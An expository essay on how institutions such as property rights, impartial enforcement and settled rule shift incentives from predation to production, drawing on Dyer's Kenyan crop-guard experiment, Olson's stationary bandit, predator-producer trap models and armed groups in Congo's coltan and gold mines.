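# Institutions that turn competition from predation into production

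## Producing, taking, and the rules that decide between them

People earn a living either by making things or by taking what others have made, and a society's rules strongly influence which is more profitable. Economists, historians and political scientists study those rules because the balance between the two affects how much a society produces and how much violence its members face.

In Migori County, in western Kenya, most households work the land by hand and grow maize, beans and cassava. Tomatoes would earn them more, but few plant them. For *The fruits (and vegetables) of crime* (2023), the economist Julian Dyer asked 104 smallholders which crops they would like to grow but did not for fear of theft. They most often named tomatoes, melons, kale, cabbage and spinach. These crops stay ripe for weeks, a passer-by can pick a kilo in minutes, and anybody will eat them or buy them. Farmers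 overwhelmingly expected the thief to come from their own village. A farmer who plants tomatoes must therefore guard them or accept that some will be stolen. Maize is safer because everyone already has it. What would have to change for farmers to do better by planting tomatoes than by picking a neighbour's?

Production means earning an income by adding to what exists. A farmer who grows a basket of tomatoes leaves the village one basket richer. Predation means earning an income by taking what others have produced, through force, fraud or a privileged position. A neighbour who steals the tomatoes at night is a predator in this sense, and so is a clerk who refuses to stamp a market permit until the farmer hands over a share.

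Privilege is the least obvious of those routes. Suppose the county allows only one trader to sell vegetables to its schools. He would stay in the business for 20,000 shillings a month, but he makes 50,000. The other 30,000 is rent, which is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. Rent usually exists because something keeps rivals out. Plenty of it has nothing to do with predation, such as the large rent a singer earns from a rare voice. The trader's rent is predatory because his customers pay for a restriction that adds nothing to the vegetables.

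An institution is a rule together with whatever makes people expect others to keep it. Kenyans drive on the left, and oncoming traffic does more than the police to keep them there. A property right is a claim to use something, keep others off it and sell it, which someone other than the owner will enforce. Tomato farmers in Migori have a claim to their crop, but enforcement is too unreliable to make it a full property right. Hedgerows, streams and footpaths mark the plots clearly. The local chief deals with theft, but more than a third of the farmers in Dyer's survey were not confident that he would manage to punish a thief if they brought him a case. Just under half thought they could identify the culprit, and half agreed that accusing another villager would damage their own standing.

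Impartial enforcement means applying a rule according to what people did, regardless of who they are. A chief enforces impartially when he fines his own nephew the same amount for stolen kale as he would fine a stranger. That is hard in a village where people are related to one another, and farmers worried that a guard from the village would collude with thieves or avoid confronting them. Dyer therefore recruited watchmen for his experiment from the Maasai, a herding people from outside the area whose dress and accent marked them as outsiders. Their reputation for guarding livestock also helped.

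### Selection without good intentions

A strategy's fitness is how well it does relative to its rivals, and so how far it spreads through imitation, the growth of those who use it, or the replacement of those who fail. The term comes from biology, and Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) gave economists the version used here.

Alchian criticized economists' habit of describing firms as if they maximized profit. Under uncertainty, he pointed out, each action has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can know in advance which action will be most profitable. Economists can still predict a good deal about firms, because those that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever they intended. A survivor only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners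 are loafing.

He illustrated the point with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might call them wise and far-sighted, though they were merely lucky. If the petrol stations were moved to another road, some of the stranded travellers would start up again and a new pattern of traffic would appear, although no traveller had changed course.

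Real people do look ahead, and Alchian brought this back into his account as imitation and trial and error. Firms copy what seems to have worked for others, including the customary mark-up, and some copy badly and stumble on an improvement. The average firm can also change without any copying, because some firms grow more than others. Suppose that wages rise and every businessman tells an interviewer that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour per machine now have lower costs than the rest, so they are more likely to survive and grow. The average firm therefore ends up using less labour, even if all the businessmen were telling the truth.

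Farmers in Migori also imitated one another. None of them had hired a watchman in the season before the experiment. During it, 15 percent of the farmers to whom Dyer had offered no guard found one themselves, usually after seeing guards at work on other farms, according to *Farmers and the fear of crime*, a summary of the trial by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized experiments on poverty.

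Alchian was writing about firms in a market, and he did not discuss thieves. Yet nothing in his mechanism depends on where an income came from. If raiding keeps raiders fed and armed while the people they raid go hungry, young men will copy the raiders, successful bands will grow, and farmers will give up or leave. Raiding is then the fitter strategy even as the total amount of food shrinks. (It has a limit, since raiders need somebody to raid, and simple models of predators and producers work out where that limit falls.)

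This is a reason to be careful with a common use of Alchian's article. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a study of the origins of his ideas, notes that evolutionary economists praise the article as a revival of their tradition, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of profit maximization. Mainstream readers can slide from "it survived" to "it must be efficient", an inference Alchian did little to support. He borrowed an example from the French mathematician Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and each pair tosses a coin once a second for eight hours a day, stopping only when the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. After ten years a hundred-odd pairs will still be playing, and after a thousand years the heirs of about a dozen pairs will be. A clan or regime that has lasted for centuries may also owe its age to luck, or to the weakness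 of its rivals.

An institution changes which conduct brings in an income, and so which conduct survives, and it can do this without changing anyone's motives. Dyer's experiment comes fairly close to showing this. He recruited 585 farmers in 76 villages, chose some of the villages at random, and offered the farmers there a watchman for six weeks, with about 90 percent of the wages subsidized. Of those farmers, 87 percent accepted. They became 39 percentage points less likely than the other farmers to describe their farms as poorly secured. Among farmers without the offer, 18 percent said that better security had led them to start a crop or give it more land. The offer raised that share by 14 percentage points, and farmers who received it were more than three times as likely to start growing tomatoes or give them more land.

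Dyer found no evidence that the guarded farmers thought differently about the wrongness of theft or trusted their neighbours more than before. But they suspected their neighbours less of stealing while the farm was empty, and they reported roughly half as many disputes over interference with their crops. The neighbours were presumably no more honest, but they had less opportunity to steal.

Many of these figures are farmers' own reports of how they had changed, and farmers who received a cheap guard may have wanted to sound grateful. The trial is also better evidence of foresight than of selection. The farmers chose their crops before the watchmen arrived, relying on a promise, and one season is too short for any of them to fail or take over a neighbour's land.

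### What theft costs

When a thief takes a basket of tomatoes worth 300 shillings, the farmer loses 300 shillings, the thief gains 300 shillings, and the village has the same number of tomatoes. Economists call this a transfer. Some of them object to counting the thief's gain, but if it is counted, the transfer itself causes no net loss, and the harm theft does to society must come from something else.

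The American economist Gordon Tullock argued that people work to obtain transfers, and that this work uses up real resources. His paper *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted by Springer in 2008) began with the tiny numbers economists kept getting when they measured the harm that monopolies and tariffs do. Econlib's short biography, *Gordon Tullock*, cites one estimate for monopoly of about 0.1 percent of American national product. In 1962 the economist Robert Mundell had warned that somebody would soon conclude from such studies that economics no longer mattered. The standard method counted only the purchases that high prices discouraged and treated the monopolist's extra profit as a transfer, so it left out the resources people used to obtain that profit.

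Theft is the simplest case. An essay on Econlib, an online economics library, uses dishwashers as an example. If stealing pays better than washing dishes, some dishwashers become thieves. As more of them do, easy targets run out and victims install locks, bars and alarms, until the next dishwasher would be about as well off washing dishes as stealing.

Cowen and Tabarrok, in *The Opportunity Costs of Rent Seeking*, write the sum out. Call the value of the stolen goods C, and call L what the thief's time and crowbars would have earned in honest use. Then

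cost of theft = C − C + L = L.

The victim's loss and the thief's gain cancel, leaving the wasted effort. As in the dishwasher example, competition among thieves pushes the value of that effort, L, up until it equals the value of the stolen goods, C. So if burglars carry off goods worth 10,000 shillings, they have also used up about 10,000 shillings' worth of time and tools. The value of the stolen goods, which looked like a harmless transfer, therefore measures the waste. This equality depends on strong assumptions, namely free entry into burglary, thieves who do not mind risk, and nobody acting strategically. Cowen and Tabarrok say that relaxing them can push the waste up or down.

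Cowen and Tabarrok also correct Tullock, who by 1989 was arguing that the true cost of theft is 2C, because society loses both the thief's effort and the plumbing he might have done instead. They answer that a single thief who turns plumber collects the full value of his plumbing in wages, so everyone else gains only from the end of the waste. But when many thieves switch, plumbing gets cheaper and every customer gains. Adding up the harm of theft one burglar at a time therefore undervalues a rule that stops burglary in general, which is one reason to judge institutions as a whole.

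Their formula leaves out the victim's side. *The Cost of Transfers* (Tullock, 1971) widened the argument to the resources people spend on keeping what they have, and applied it to bargaining, charity, government redistribution and war as well as theft. A writer for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, objects to calling locks a waste, because any sensible system of protecting property would have owners take some precautions, which is cheaper than posting police at every house around the clock. Locks are money well spent where there are thieves, but a village without thieves could spend that money on seed. The same is true of the wages of chiefs, judges and policemen, so an institution is worthwhile only if it saves more than it costs.

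The remaining loss is the hardest to see because it consists of goods that nobody produced. Crime records don't include tomatoes that were never planted. Dyer estimated part of this loss by offering some farmers guards to reduce their fear of theft. Those farmers harvested crops worth about 15 percent more per acre. The estimate is shaky, because chance would produce a gap that large between 5 and 10 percent of the time if the guards had made no difference.

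Surprisingly, the gain came mainly from crops that tempt thieves less, such as cassava, while tomatoes and kale contributed little. Dyer attributes this to farmers having more time for cassava once they no longer had to watch their kale. He had no record of the hours spent on each crop, so the evidence is indirect (guarded farmers put more fertilizer on their cassava), but the explanation is plausible. If he is right, guarding and lost production are hard to separate in practice, since every hour a farmer spends guarding is an hour not spent growing something.

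Farmers had not hired watchmen before because it did not pay for a single farmer. Six weeks of a Maasai guard cost about 18,000 shillings, or 180 dollars, and the larger harvest on a farm of average size was worth about 15,000. A local guard cost 12,000 and would roughly have covered his wages if he guarded as well, but the farmers doubted that he would. Some of the benefit also went to people who had paid nothing, since farmers near the guarded farms reported less theft too in a small extra sample. Dyer found no sign that the thieves had moved on to the next village, although his trial could have detected only a large shift. He concludes that this kind of protection calls for collective action.

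Societies have built that protection from several parts. A single holder of force, such as the settled ruler whom the economist Mancur Olson called a stationary bandit, can stop everyone else's plunder. Ending private war, feuds and duels removes violence as a way of pressing a claim. Property secure against both neighbours and the ruler lets people invest in things that either would like to have. Impartial courts let strangers deal with one another. Open entry lets anyone found a firm or a political party, and newcomers compete rents away.

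Even together, these leave gaps. Rivals with secure property rights can still spend a prize's whole value fighting over it, for instance by lobbying. On blockchains, which are shared ledgers kept by many computers with no sovereign over them, whoever chooses the order of the transactions can profit from that choice. A thousand people can copy code or data while the owner still has the original. Researchers are also now asking the farmer's question about AI agents, which buy, sell and make contracts with little supervision. They want to know which rules would make producing more profitable than taking for these agents, and who would enforce those rules.

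## When taking pays better than producing

Cheap watchmen were enough to get farmers in Migori to plant crops they had been avoiding. Many societies have gone centuries without such protection, although it would have made most people in them richer. This is partly because rulers and other powerful people profited from the disorder. But disorder can also persist when nobody profits from it, because taking can remain each person's best choice as long as enough others are taking.

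### What enterprising people do

The economist William Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, hypothesized that societies differ somewhat in how many entrepreneurs they have, but much more in what those entrepreneurs do. He disagreed with the common view that economic stagnation comes from a shortage of enterprise. He defined entrepreneurs broadly, as people who are ingenious at adding to their own wealth, power and prestige, so a baron who finds a new way to bring down a castle wall counts as much as a man who builds a better mill. What entrepreneurs do depends heavily on which activities bring money and respect under the rules of the time.

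In ancient Rome, a man of good standing could respectably grow rich from land, moneylending or public office. Cicero, by reputation an honest governor, came home from the province of Cilicia with 2.2 million sesterces in legitimate profits, more than three times the annual income he had once said was enough for a life of luxury. Commerce fell largely to former slaves, who carried a stigma for life. The Romans had the water mill by the first century BC, but historians find little evidence that they used it much before the third century AD.

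Imperial China gave its best rewards to people who passed examinations in subjects such as Confucian philosophy and calligraphy. Under the Sung dynasty (960 to 1270), the state held these examinations every three years, and only several hundred people in the whole country passed each time. Officials often went into debt to win a post and recovered the money from the people they governed. Merchants could become rich, but they had low standing and the emperor might confiscate their property, so rich merchants often spent their money preparing their sons for the examinations. Sung China had paper, gunpowder and sophisticated water clocks, yet some historians argue that these inventions did not make industry flourish.

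In the early Middle Ages, European nobles mostly pursued wealth by seizing one another's land and castles. To resist attack, they replaced wooden castles with stone ones and square towers with round ones, which had no corners for attackers to dig under. By the end of the eleventh century, the rewards had shifted towards production. Towns had won protection from arbitrary taxes and confiscation, and the church had restrained some of the barons' fighting. Water mills spread across France and southern England, and soon they were sawing wood and hammering cloth as well as grinding grain. By the early fourteenth century, 68 mills stood along less than a mile of the Seine in Paris. Cistercian monks, who often paid no tolls or tithes, were among the most eager builders. They also sought privileges, and after building a mill they would sue to stop their neighbours from using mills driven by animals.

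This is a weak test of the hypothesis, as Baumol acknowledged. He worked entirely from other scholars' books, claimed no contribution to economic history and warned that specialists dispute many of the accounts. The Hundred Years' War had made soldiering pay better again when the medieval boom ended in the fourteenth century, but plague and perhaps a colder climate also contributed to the decline. Some historians explain Rome's neglect of the water mill by its abundance of slaves. Baumol answered that slaves cost money to feed, so a landlord who wanted to get richer would still have gained from a mill, though he allowed that Roman landlords may have managed their estates badly. He also never measured how many enterprising people each society had, so his claim that societies differ less in the number of such people than in how they use their talents is still a conjecture.

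Baumol wanted to identify something policymakers could change. Nobody knows how to revive a nation's spirit of enterprise, but a parliament can stop a king from granting monopolies, as England's did in 1624. Baumol left open how a society comes to want better rules, and he said little about how the reward for taking depends partly on how many other people are doing it.

### How a society gets stuck

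In *Predator or prey?*, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2003) built a model around that dependence. They assumed that predators and producers come from one pool. Unlike foxes and rabbits, people going into business can choose between running a shop and extorting money from shopkeepers. The model is meant for countries where the state protects property badly, such as Russia after communism. The paper cites an estimate that criminal gangs controlled 40,000 Russian businesses in 1994.

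An example with invented numbers shows how their model works. In a village of 100 people, each person chooses whether to produce or to rob. A producer makes 10 and loses 6 if robbed. Each predator robs one producer, but if predators outnumber producers, they share the takings.

If there are 20 predators and 80 producers at the start, the predators rob 20 of the producers. Each producer therefore has a one-in-four chance of losing 6 and keeps 8.5 on average. A predator gets only 6, so predators switch to producing until none are left.

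With 40 predators, two in every three producers lose 6, and the average producer keeps 6, the same as a predator gets. This is the tipping point, because if one more person takes up robbery, predators get slightly more than the average producer keeps, and others follow. At 50 predators, every producer loses 6 and keeps 4, while a predator still gets 6. Beyond that, predators compete for the same victims. Their number stops growing at 60, when they take 240 from the 40 producers and get 4 each, the same as a producer keeps.

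| Predators | What a producer keeps, on average | What a predator gets | Output of the village |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.5 | 6 | 800 |
| 40 | 6 | 6 | 600 |
| 50 | 4 | 6 | 500 |
| 60 | 4 | 4 | 400 |
| 80 | 4 | 1.5 | 200 |

Everyone now earns 4, and the village produces 400. Without predators, everyone would earn 10 and the village would produce 1,000, so even the predators would more than double their incomes. But a predator who reforms alone gains nothing, because someone robs him and he still ends up with 4, while the remaining predators get about 4.2. If 15 reformed together, they would each earn about 5.1, but the remaining 45 would get 6, so the reformers would be tempted to go back. At least 21 of the 60 would have to reform together before producing paid better than robbing.

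Where a village ends up therefore depends on how many predators it starts with. If two villages had the same soil, people and laws, but one began with 39 predators and the other with 41, the first would end up two and a half times as rich.

A decade before the Norwegian model, Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Why Is Rent-Seeking So Costly to Growth?*, found a good and a bad outcome in a model of a farm economy. They defined rent-seeking as any redistributive activity that takes up resources, and gave three reasons why it can become more attractive as it spreads. Some of its costs come only once, so when a country has a legal code, each further lawsuit costs little. Attack creates a demand for defence, which draws more people into fighting over wealth. And a corrupt official has less to fear when his colleagues are corrupt too. The village leaves out these effects, so its trap is, if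 anything, too easy to escape.

Career choices make the problem last longer. The economist Daron Acemoglu pointed out in 1995 that someone who takes up rent-seeking usually stays in it for years, so that person's choice affects the rewards the next generation faces when it chooses a career.

### What it takes to get out

Small improvements in enforcement may not help. Suppose the village chief starts to punish thieves, and a predator can expect to lose 1 in fines. Some predators give up, which leaves more victims for the rest, and the number of predators settles at about 55 instead of 60. After fines, everyone still earns 4. Murphy and colleagues likewise found that minor improvements in property rights leave the bad outcome in place in the farm economy.

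If the expected fine is above 2, however, the bad outcome disappears. Robbery's advantage over production is greatest with 50 predators, when a predator gets 6 and a producer keeps 4. An expected fine above 2 exceeds even that advantage, so producing yields more however many predators there are, and their number falls from any starting point.

An expected fine of 2.1 could mean that one predator in ten pays a fine of 21 and the other nine go unpunished. Each successful theft would still yield 6, and a predator would still clear 3.9 on average. Enforcement only has to make taking less profitable than producing, which matters because enforcement is expensive. *Property Rights, Corruption and the Allocation of Talent* (Acemoglu and Verdier, 1998) sets out a model in which the best policy often stops short of full enforcement and may tolerate some corruption.

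Once predation has died out, the village could stop fining people, because a lone predator would get 6 while their neighbours make 10. But without fines, the village would return to the bad outcome if a failed harvest or a war pushed more than 40 people into robbery.

A poor society may also be unable to pay for the enforcement that would free it from predation. Suppose the village punishes thieves with jail, which brings in no revenue and costs 100 to run. If all 100 people produce, each pays 1. If only 40 produce, each pays 2.5 and has 1.5 left after the tax and the robbery. A predator who expects to lose 2.1 to jail has 1.9 left, so he keeps stealing. Mehlum and colleagues make the same argument about countries. The larger the modern part of an economy, the lower the tax rate needed to pay for a given standard of law enforcement. In a poor country, that rate may be high enough to make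 production unattractive again.

Their model also implies that predators in the trap would earn more if they took less. If each robbery in the village took 5.5 instead of 6, more people would find production worthwhile, so there would be more to steal. There would be 45 producers and 55 predators, and everyone would earn 4.5. If robberies took less than 5, there would be no trap. In the model, predators demand as much as it would cost the victim to defend himself, so cheaper self-defence would reduce what they take.

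Mehlum and colleagues also describe a way out through growth, which the village is too simple to show. Modern firms have fixed costs, such as the cost of a factory, and the profits of one firm become spending on the goods of others. Let *y* be a firm's sales, *m* its margin before fixed costs, *s* the share of sales that a predator takes, and *F* the fixed cost. A firm that has to pay a predator keeps (*m* − *s*)*y* − *F*, and a predator with a victim to himself gets *sy*. The trap exists only if the predator does better when predators and producers are equally numerous, which means that

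(*m* − 2*s*)*y* < *F*.

As the number of entrepreneurs grows, each firm sells more, and the left-hand side can exceed *F*. A country with enough new entrepreneurs can therefore grow out of predation without any reform, provided that *s* is not too large. A country with few newcomers stays poor. An economy is also more likely to leave the trap if people expect it to, because more of them will start firms even while extortion pays better. Widespread pessimism can likewise pull a healthy economy into the trap.

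The paper does not test its model against data, and some of its assumptions are crude. For example, it assumes that predators have no costs and waste nothing when they collide with one another. It also assumes that everyone is an opportunist, but the trap remains even if some people would never steal and others always would, as long as there are enough opportunists.

### Engineers and lawyers

Predation does more lasting damage if it attracts the ablest people. *The Allocation of Talent* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1991) examines this problem. Some people have a gift for one thing, such as singing, but others are clever and energetic enough to do well in almost any career. People in the second group go where being slightly better than the next person pays most, which depends on how large an operation they can run and how much of the proceeds they can keep. An official with wide discretion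 can collect bribes from a whole province, while an engineer in a large company may struggle to prove which improvement was hers.

In their model, each generation of entrepreneurs copies the best methods of the one before, so the economy grows at a rate set by its ablest entrepreneur. If predation attracts only less able people, the country is poorer but grows just as fast. If it attracts the ablest, the country grows more slowly and the loss increases every year. They add in a 1993 paper that corrupt officials hurt innovators most, because a new firm needs permits and licences that an established one already has, and it has less cash for bribes and no lobby to defend it.

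Murphy and colleagues used the share of each country's college students studying engineering in 1970 as a rough measure of talent going into production, and the share studying law as a rough measure of talent going into rent-seeking. They compared these shares with growth in income per person from 1970 to 1985, in 91 countries and again in the 55 with at least 10,000 students. The table gives the change in annual growth, in percentage points, associated with an extra 10 percent of students in each subject. An increase of that size would roughly double the average country's share.

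| Countries compared | Engineering | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 91, allowing for income in 1960 | +0.54 | −0.31 (not significant) |
| 55, allowing for income in 1960 | +1.25 | −0.65 (not significant) |
| 91, allowing also for investment, schooling, government spending and coups | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.24 (not significant) |
| 55, with the same allowances | +0.54 (just short of significant) | −0.78 |

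The signs mostly fit the theory, but chance could easily account for the law result in three of the four comparisons. The engineering result disappears in the full set of countries once the calculation allows for investment, schooling and the other factors. Countries with many engineering students also invested more, sent more children to primary school and spent less on government. Murphy and colleagues suggest that some countries simply do many things right at once, and they admit they do not know what ultimately causes the pattern. A growing industrial economy also gives students a reason to choose engineering, so growth probably explains some of the link. Their conclusion that lawyers "are indeed bad" for growth is stronger than these numbers allow.

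The number of law students is also a poor measure of predation. A lawyer who drafts a contract between two strangers helps them trade, and the number of lawyers depends partly on the rules for lawsuits. Baumol gives Japan as an example. When he wrote, a Japanese firm that wanted to sue another on antitrust grounds first needed permission from the Japan Fair Trade Commission, which rarely gave it. In the United States, a firm that won such a case could collect three times its losses. Japan's small number of lawsuits, which people often attribute to a cultural dislike of litigation, may partly reflect its rules.

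### When anarchy lasts

The Norwegian model divides people into producers and predators. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, analysed a situation in which everyone does some of both. Each contestant splits his effort between working the resources he holds and fighting to keep them or take more, and no authority imposes rules. Hirshleifer's examples include the gangs of Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals. He argued that this kind of anarchy is a spontaneous order, because each side can settle into a steady division between work and fighting. It is also fragile and lasts only under two conditions.

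One condition is that extra fighting effort must bring strongly diminishing returns. A common formula in the economics of conflict raises each side's effort to a power, called the decisiveness of fighting, and divides the prize in proportion to the results. If one side fights twice as hard as the other and decisiveness is one half, the stronger side gets about 59 percent of the prize, and the weaker side keeps enough to carry on. If decisiveness is 2, the stronger side gets 80 percent, which it can use to fight harder in the next round. Good walls and difficult terrain lower decisiveness, and weapons that turn a small advantage into a rout raise it.

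The other condition is that people must earn enough to survive. When either condition fails, anarchy can give way to formless disorder, which Hirshleifer called amorphy, or to something more organized, such as a hierarchy. The village of 100 would fail the second condition if a person needed 5 to live, since everyone earns 4 when there are 60 predators. Some villagers would then starve or leave, and others might submit to anyone strong enough to stop the robbing.

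## Rulers who tax instead of plunder

A few families who keep robbing one another can agree to stop. Mancur Olson argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that a million people cannot, and that most large governments began when a bandit found it more profitable to settle in one place.

Olson's reasoning starts with who bears the cost of peace and who benefits from it. Suppose that keeping watch for a year costs a family 50 and prevents losses of 1,000 across the community. In a band of ten families, each family saves 100, so it would gain by keeping watch even if nobody else did. In a country of 200,000 families, each saves only 0.005, so everyone waits for someone else to do it. Families in a small band can also see who shirks and refuse to help him in return. Olson noted that hunter-gatherer bands of 50 to 100 people usually keep the peace by consensus, often without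 a chief, and split up if a quarrel becomes too bitter. He knew of no large society that had obtained order through an agreement among its members. The tomato farmers of Migori had a milder version of this problem, since a watchman cost more than he would save any one of them.

### The bandit who stays

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China. Each conquered a territory, made himself its lord, taxed the people heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for using his army against bandits, and he defeated a large roving band led by White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. Olson wondered why people would prefer a warlord who kept taking their money to bandits who robbed them and moved on.

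A roving bandit plunders a place and moves on. If he left a farmer half her grain, the next gang would take it, so he has no reason to leave her anything. Farmers who expect to be plundered grow little, and soon there is little to steal. A bandit who holds a territory and keeps other gangs out can gain by taking less. If a farmer knows that he will take 40 sacks of every 100 and that nobody will take the other 60, she has a reason to plant. She may also save up for an ox, which would give him a bigger harvest to tax the next year.

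A stationary bandit, who stays in one territory and taxes it, also has reasons to behave like a government. Theft and murder by others reduce what he can tax, so he hunts down thieves and forbids murder. He builds a road if it would raise the harvest enough for the extra taxes to cover its cost. Olson called his stake in the territory an encompassing interest, meaning a share in a society's income large enough that its holder gains from the society's growth.

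Olson disliked the phrase "predatory state" for this kind of rule. He compared the ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and the roving bandit to a wolf among elk. The comparison is apt, but a rancher looks after his cattle for his own gain. Whatever the ruler keeps after paying for order and roads is still income from taking, which he gets through a privileged position backed by force.

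Olson credited stationary bandits with much of the progress of civilization from Sargon of Akkad, who built an empire in ancient Mesopotamia, to Louis XVI. He supported this claim with examples rather than data, and conceded in a note that many of the most remarkable advances came from places that were not autocracies, such as Athens, the north Italian city-states and the seventeenth-century Netherlands.

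### How much he takes and what he builds

A villager in southern Italy, whom Olson had read about as a student, defended monarchy on the grounds that a king owns the country and, like the owner of a house, fixes the wiring when it goes wrong. Olson agreed that a king has reason to maintain the country, but compared him to a landlord who owns every house in it, and the labour of everyone in them, and who can therefore charge a monopoly rent on all of it.

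McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, worked out how high that rent would be. In their model, the ruler chooses a tax rate *t* and an amount *G* to spend on public goods, such as courts, roads and protection against theft. *Y*(*G*) is what the economy could produce with those public goods if taxes discouraged nobody. Taxes do discourage people, so only a share *r*(*t*) of that output appears. The ruler's revenue is the tax rate times actual output, and he keeps what is left after paying for the public goods:

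*t* · *r*(*t*) · *Y*(*G*) − *G*.

If the ruler raises *t*, he takes a larger share of a smaller output. His best rate is the one at which a further increase would shrink output enough to stop his revenue from growing. Because his revenue is proportional to *Y*(*G*), that rate is the same however much he spends on public goods.

Suppose that *r* = 1 − *t*, so that a tax of 10 percent reduces output by 10 percent. This assumption keeps the arithmetic simple and is not an estimate of how people behave. The village of 100 people produces 1,000 when there is no robbery or tax. The table shows what an outsider who conquered the village would collect at various tax rates, ignoring the cost of public goods. The last two columns show the total income, from work and taxes, of a group of villagers who control the government and share the tax money among themselves. The group earns a third of the village's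 market income in one column and half in the other.

| Tax rate | Output | Conqueror's revenue | Income of a ruling group that earns a third | Income of a ruling group that earns half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 333 | 500 |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 360 | 495 |
| 25% | 750 | 188 | 375 | 469 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 333 | 375 |
| 75% | 250 | 188 | 208 | 219 |

The conqueror does best with a tax rate of 50 percent. Half of the village's potential output is lost at that rate, but a lower rate would bring him less. The group that earns a third of market income does best at 25 percent. Its members also earn wages and sell crops, so a fall in output reduces both their tax revenue and their market income. The group that earns half of market income would lose by taking any tax revenue for itself.

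McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, set out the formula behind this. If a ruling group earns a fraction *F* of market income, then with taxes included it receives a share

*S* = *F* + (1 − *F*)*t*

of everything the economy produces. When *r* = 1 − *t*, the rate that suits the group best is (1 − 2*F*)/(2(1 − *F*)). That is 1/2 for a conqueror with no market income, 1/4 for a group that earns a third, and zero for a group that earns half. Such a group still taxes to pay for public goods, but it redistributes nothing. McGuire and Olson called a group with a large enough stake "super-encompassing", and proved that it provides the ideal amount of public goods.

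The ruler's share also determines what he builds. If he takes half of all income and a granary costs 10, it must raise the village's income by 20 before he gets his money back. He will therefore refuse a granary that would raise income by 15, although the village as a whole would come out ahead. In general, a ruler spends on public goods until the last unit raises income by the reciprocal of his share. A ruler with a third of all income stops when the last unit still raises income by three. (Even a community that agreed on everything would stop before the last unit brought back only one, because the taxes to pay for it discourage work.)

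The reciprocal rule can produce worse results in a democracy than in an autocracy. Olson estimated that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's earning capacity. The rule implies that such a lobby benefits from seeking more favours until they cost society a hundred times what its members gain. In this theory, a government is more restrained when its supporters own and earn a larger share of the economy. Elections help only if the winners need the votes of people who together earn a large part of the national income.

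The result about taxes is more robust than the one about public goods. In *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (2015), McGuire revised the model to let people choose how much to work. He found that heavy redistribution can shrink the tax base so much that a government spends more on public goods to make up part of the loss. A greedy ruler might then build more roads than a generous one, though his subjects would still keep less of what they earned.

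### A ruler in a hurry

A ruler who does not expect to stay in power for good may gain more by seizing property than by taxing it. Suppose a mill would sell for 100 and yields him 10 a year in tax. If he expects to rule for 30 years, leaving the mill with its owner will bring him 300. If he expects to rule for eight years, it will bring him only 80, so he gains more by seizing the mill and selling it. The break-even point is ten years if he values future income as highly as present income, and a little over fourteen years if he discounts future income at 5 percent a year.

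A ruler who worries only about next year also gains by refusing to repay his debts, printing money and failing to enforce long contracts. Olson concluded that an autocrat with no reason to care about future output becomes a roving bandit again. War has a similar effect when a ruler expects to keep some territory but does not know which, because he then has little reason to spare any particular village.

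The miller can do this calculation too, but she has to guess how long the ruler expects to last and who will follow him. If she guesses wrong, no court can help her, because an autocrat can overrule any judge. So she may decide not to build the mill even under a ruler who intends to leave it alone. Olson gave this as one reason hereditary monarchy was popular, even though a king's son is unlikely to be the best person for the job. An heir gives the king a reason to care about what happens after his death and makes a fight over the succession less likely. Olson thought that poor countries could grow very fast under a dictator with good policies, but only for one or two reigns. England found a better way to bind its rulers after 1688.

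How long a ruler can expect to stay in power depends partly on his own choices. In the model taught in CORE Econ's textbook unit *Government as economic actor*, a government that taxes too heavily strengthens the opposition and shortens its time in office. A ruler who fears losing power could tax less to stay longer, or take what he can before he falls. Olson's theory deals mainly with the second response.

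### Coltan and gold

Economists can rarely observe bandits becoming settled rulers, because statistics are usually collected only after a state exists. An exception is the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the government lost control of large areas in the 1990s and many armed groups moved in. Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra's *On the Origins of the State* (2018) examines what led some of these groups to start taxing and protecting people.

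He compared coltan, an ore used in electronics, with gold. Coltan is heavy and cheap for its weight. A miner digs about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry it out on foot in bags of up to 75 kilograms. Gold miners find a few grams a day and can hide them, sometimes by swallowing them. An armed group that blocks the path out of a mine can therefore tax coltan but not gold.

Two sudden price rises let him test whether this mattered. In 2000, manufacturers rushed to buy coltan because Sony was about to release the PlayStation 2, and the price went from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe place to put their money. Congolese armed groups caused neither rise. Surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages and worked with elders and households to reconstruct what had happened there and at the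 411 mines the villages served.

When coltan became more valuable, armed groups seized the coltan mines, set up customs posts on the way out and protected the miners. The effect was concentrated near airstrips, because planes carried the ore out. When gold became more valuable, the groups mostly ignored the mines and settled in the villages where miners' families spent the money, selling work permits, taxing the food markets, keeping accounts and holding trials. Doubling the world price of coltan raised an index of taxation, control and protection at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations, and doubling the price of gold raised a similar index in the villages by 0.33. Neither effect is huge, and both estimates rely on villagers' memories of events up to about 20 years earlier. But the locations fit the theory closely, since armed groups provided protection wherever they could see something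 to tax.

Protection was not a peaceful business. In 2000, the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, against 25 in gold areas, as groups fought over the mines. And rulers built only as much government as they needed. In villages that served coltan mines, armed groups responded to the high price by giving up the tax offices and courts they had run there, because a customs post at the mine now paid better. (Some people worry about rulers everywhere losing interest in their subjects in this way if AI came to do most of the producing.)

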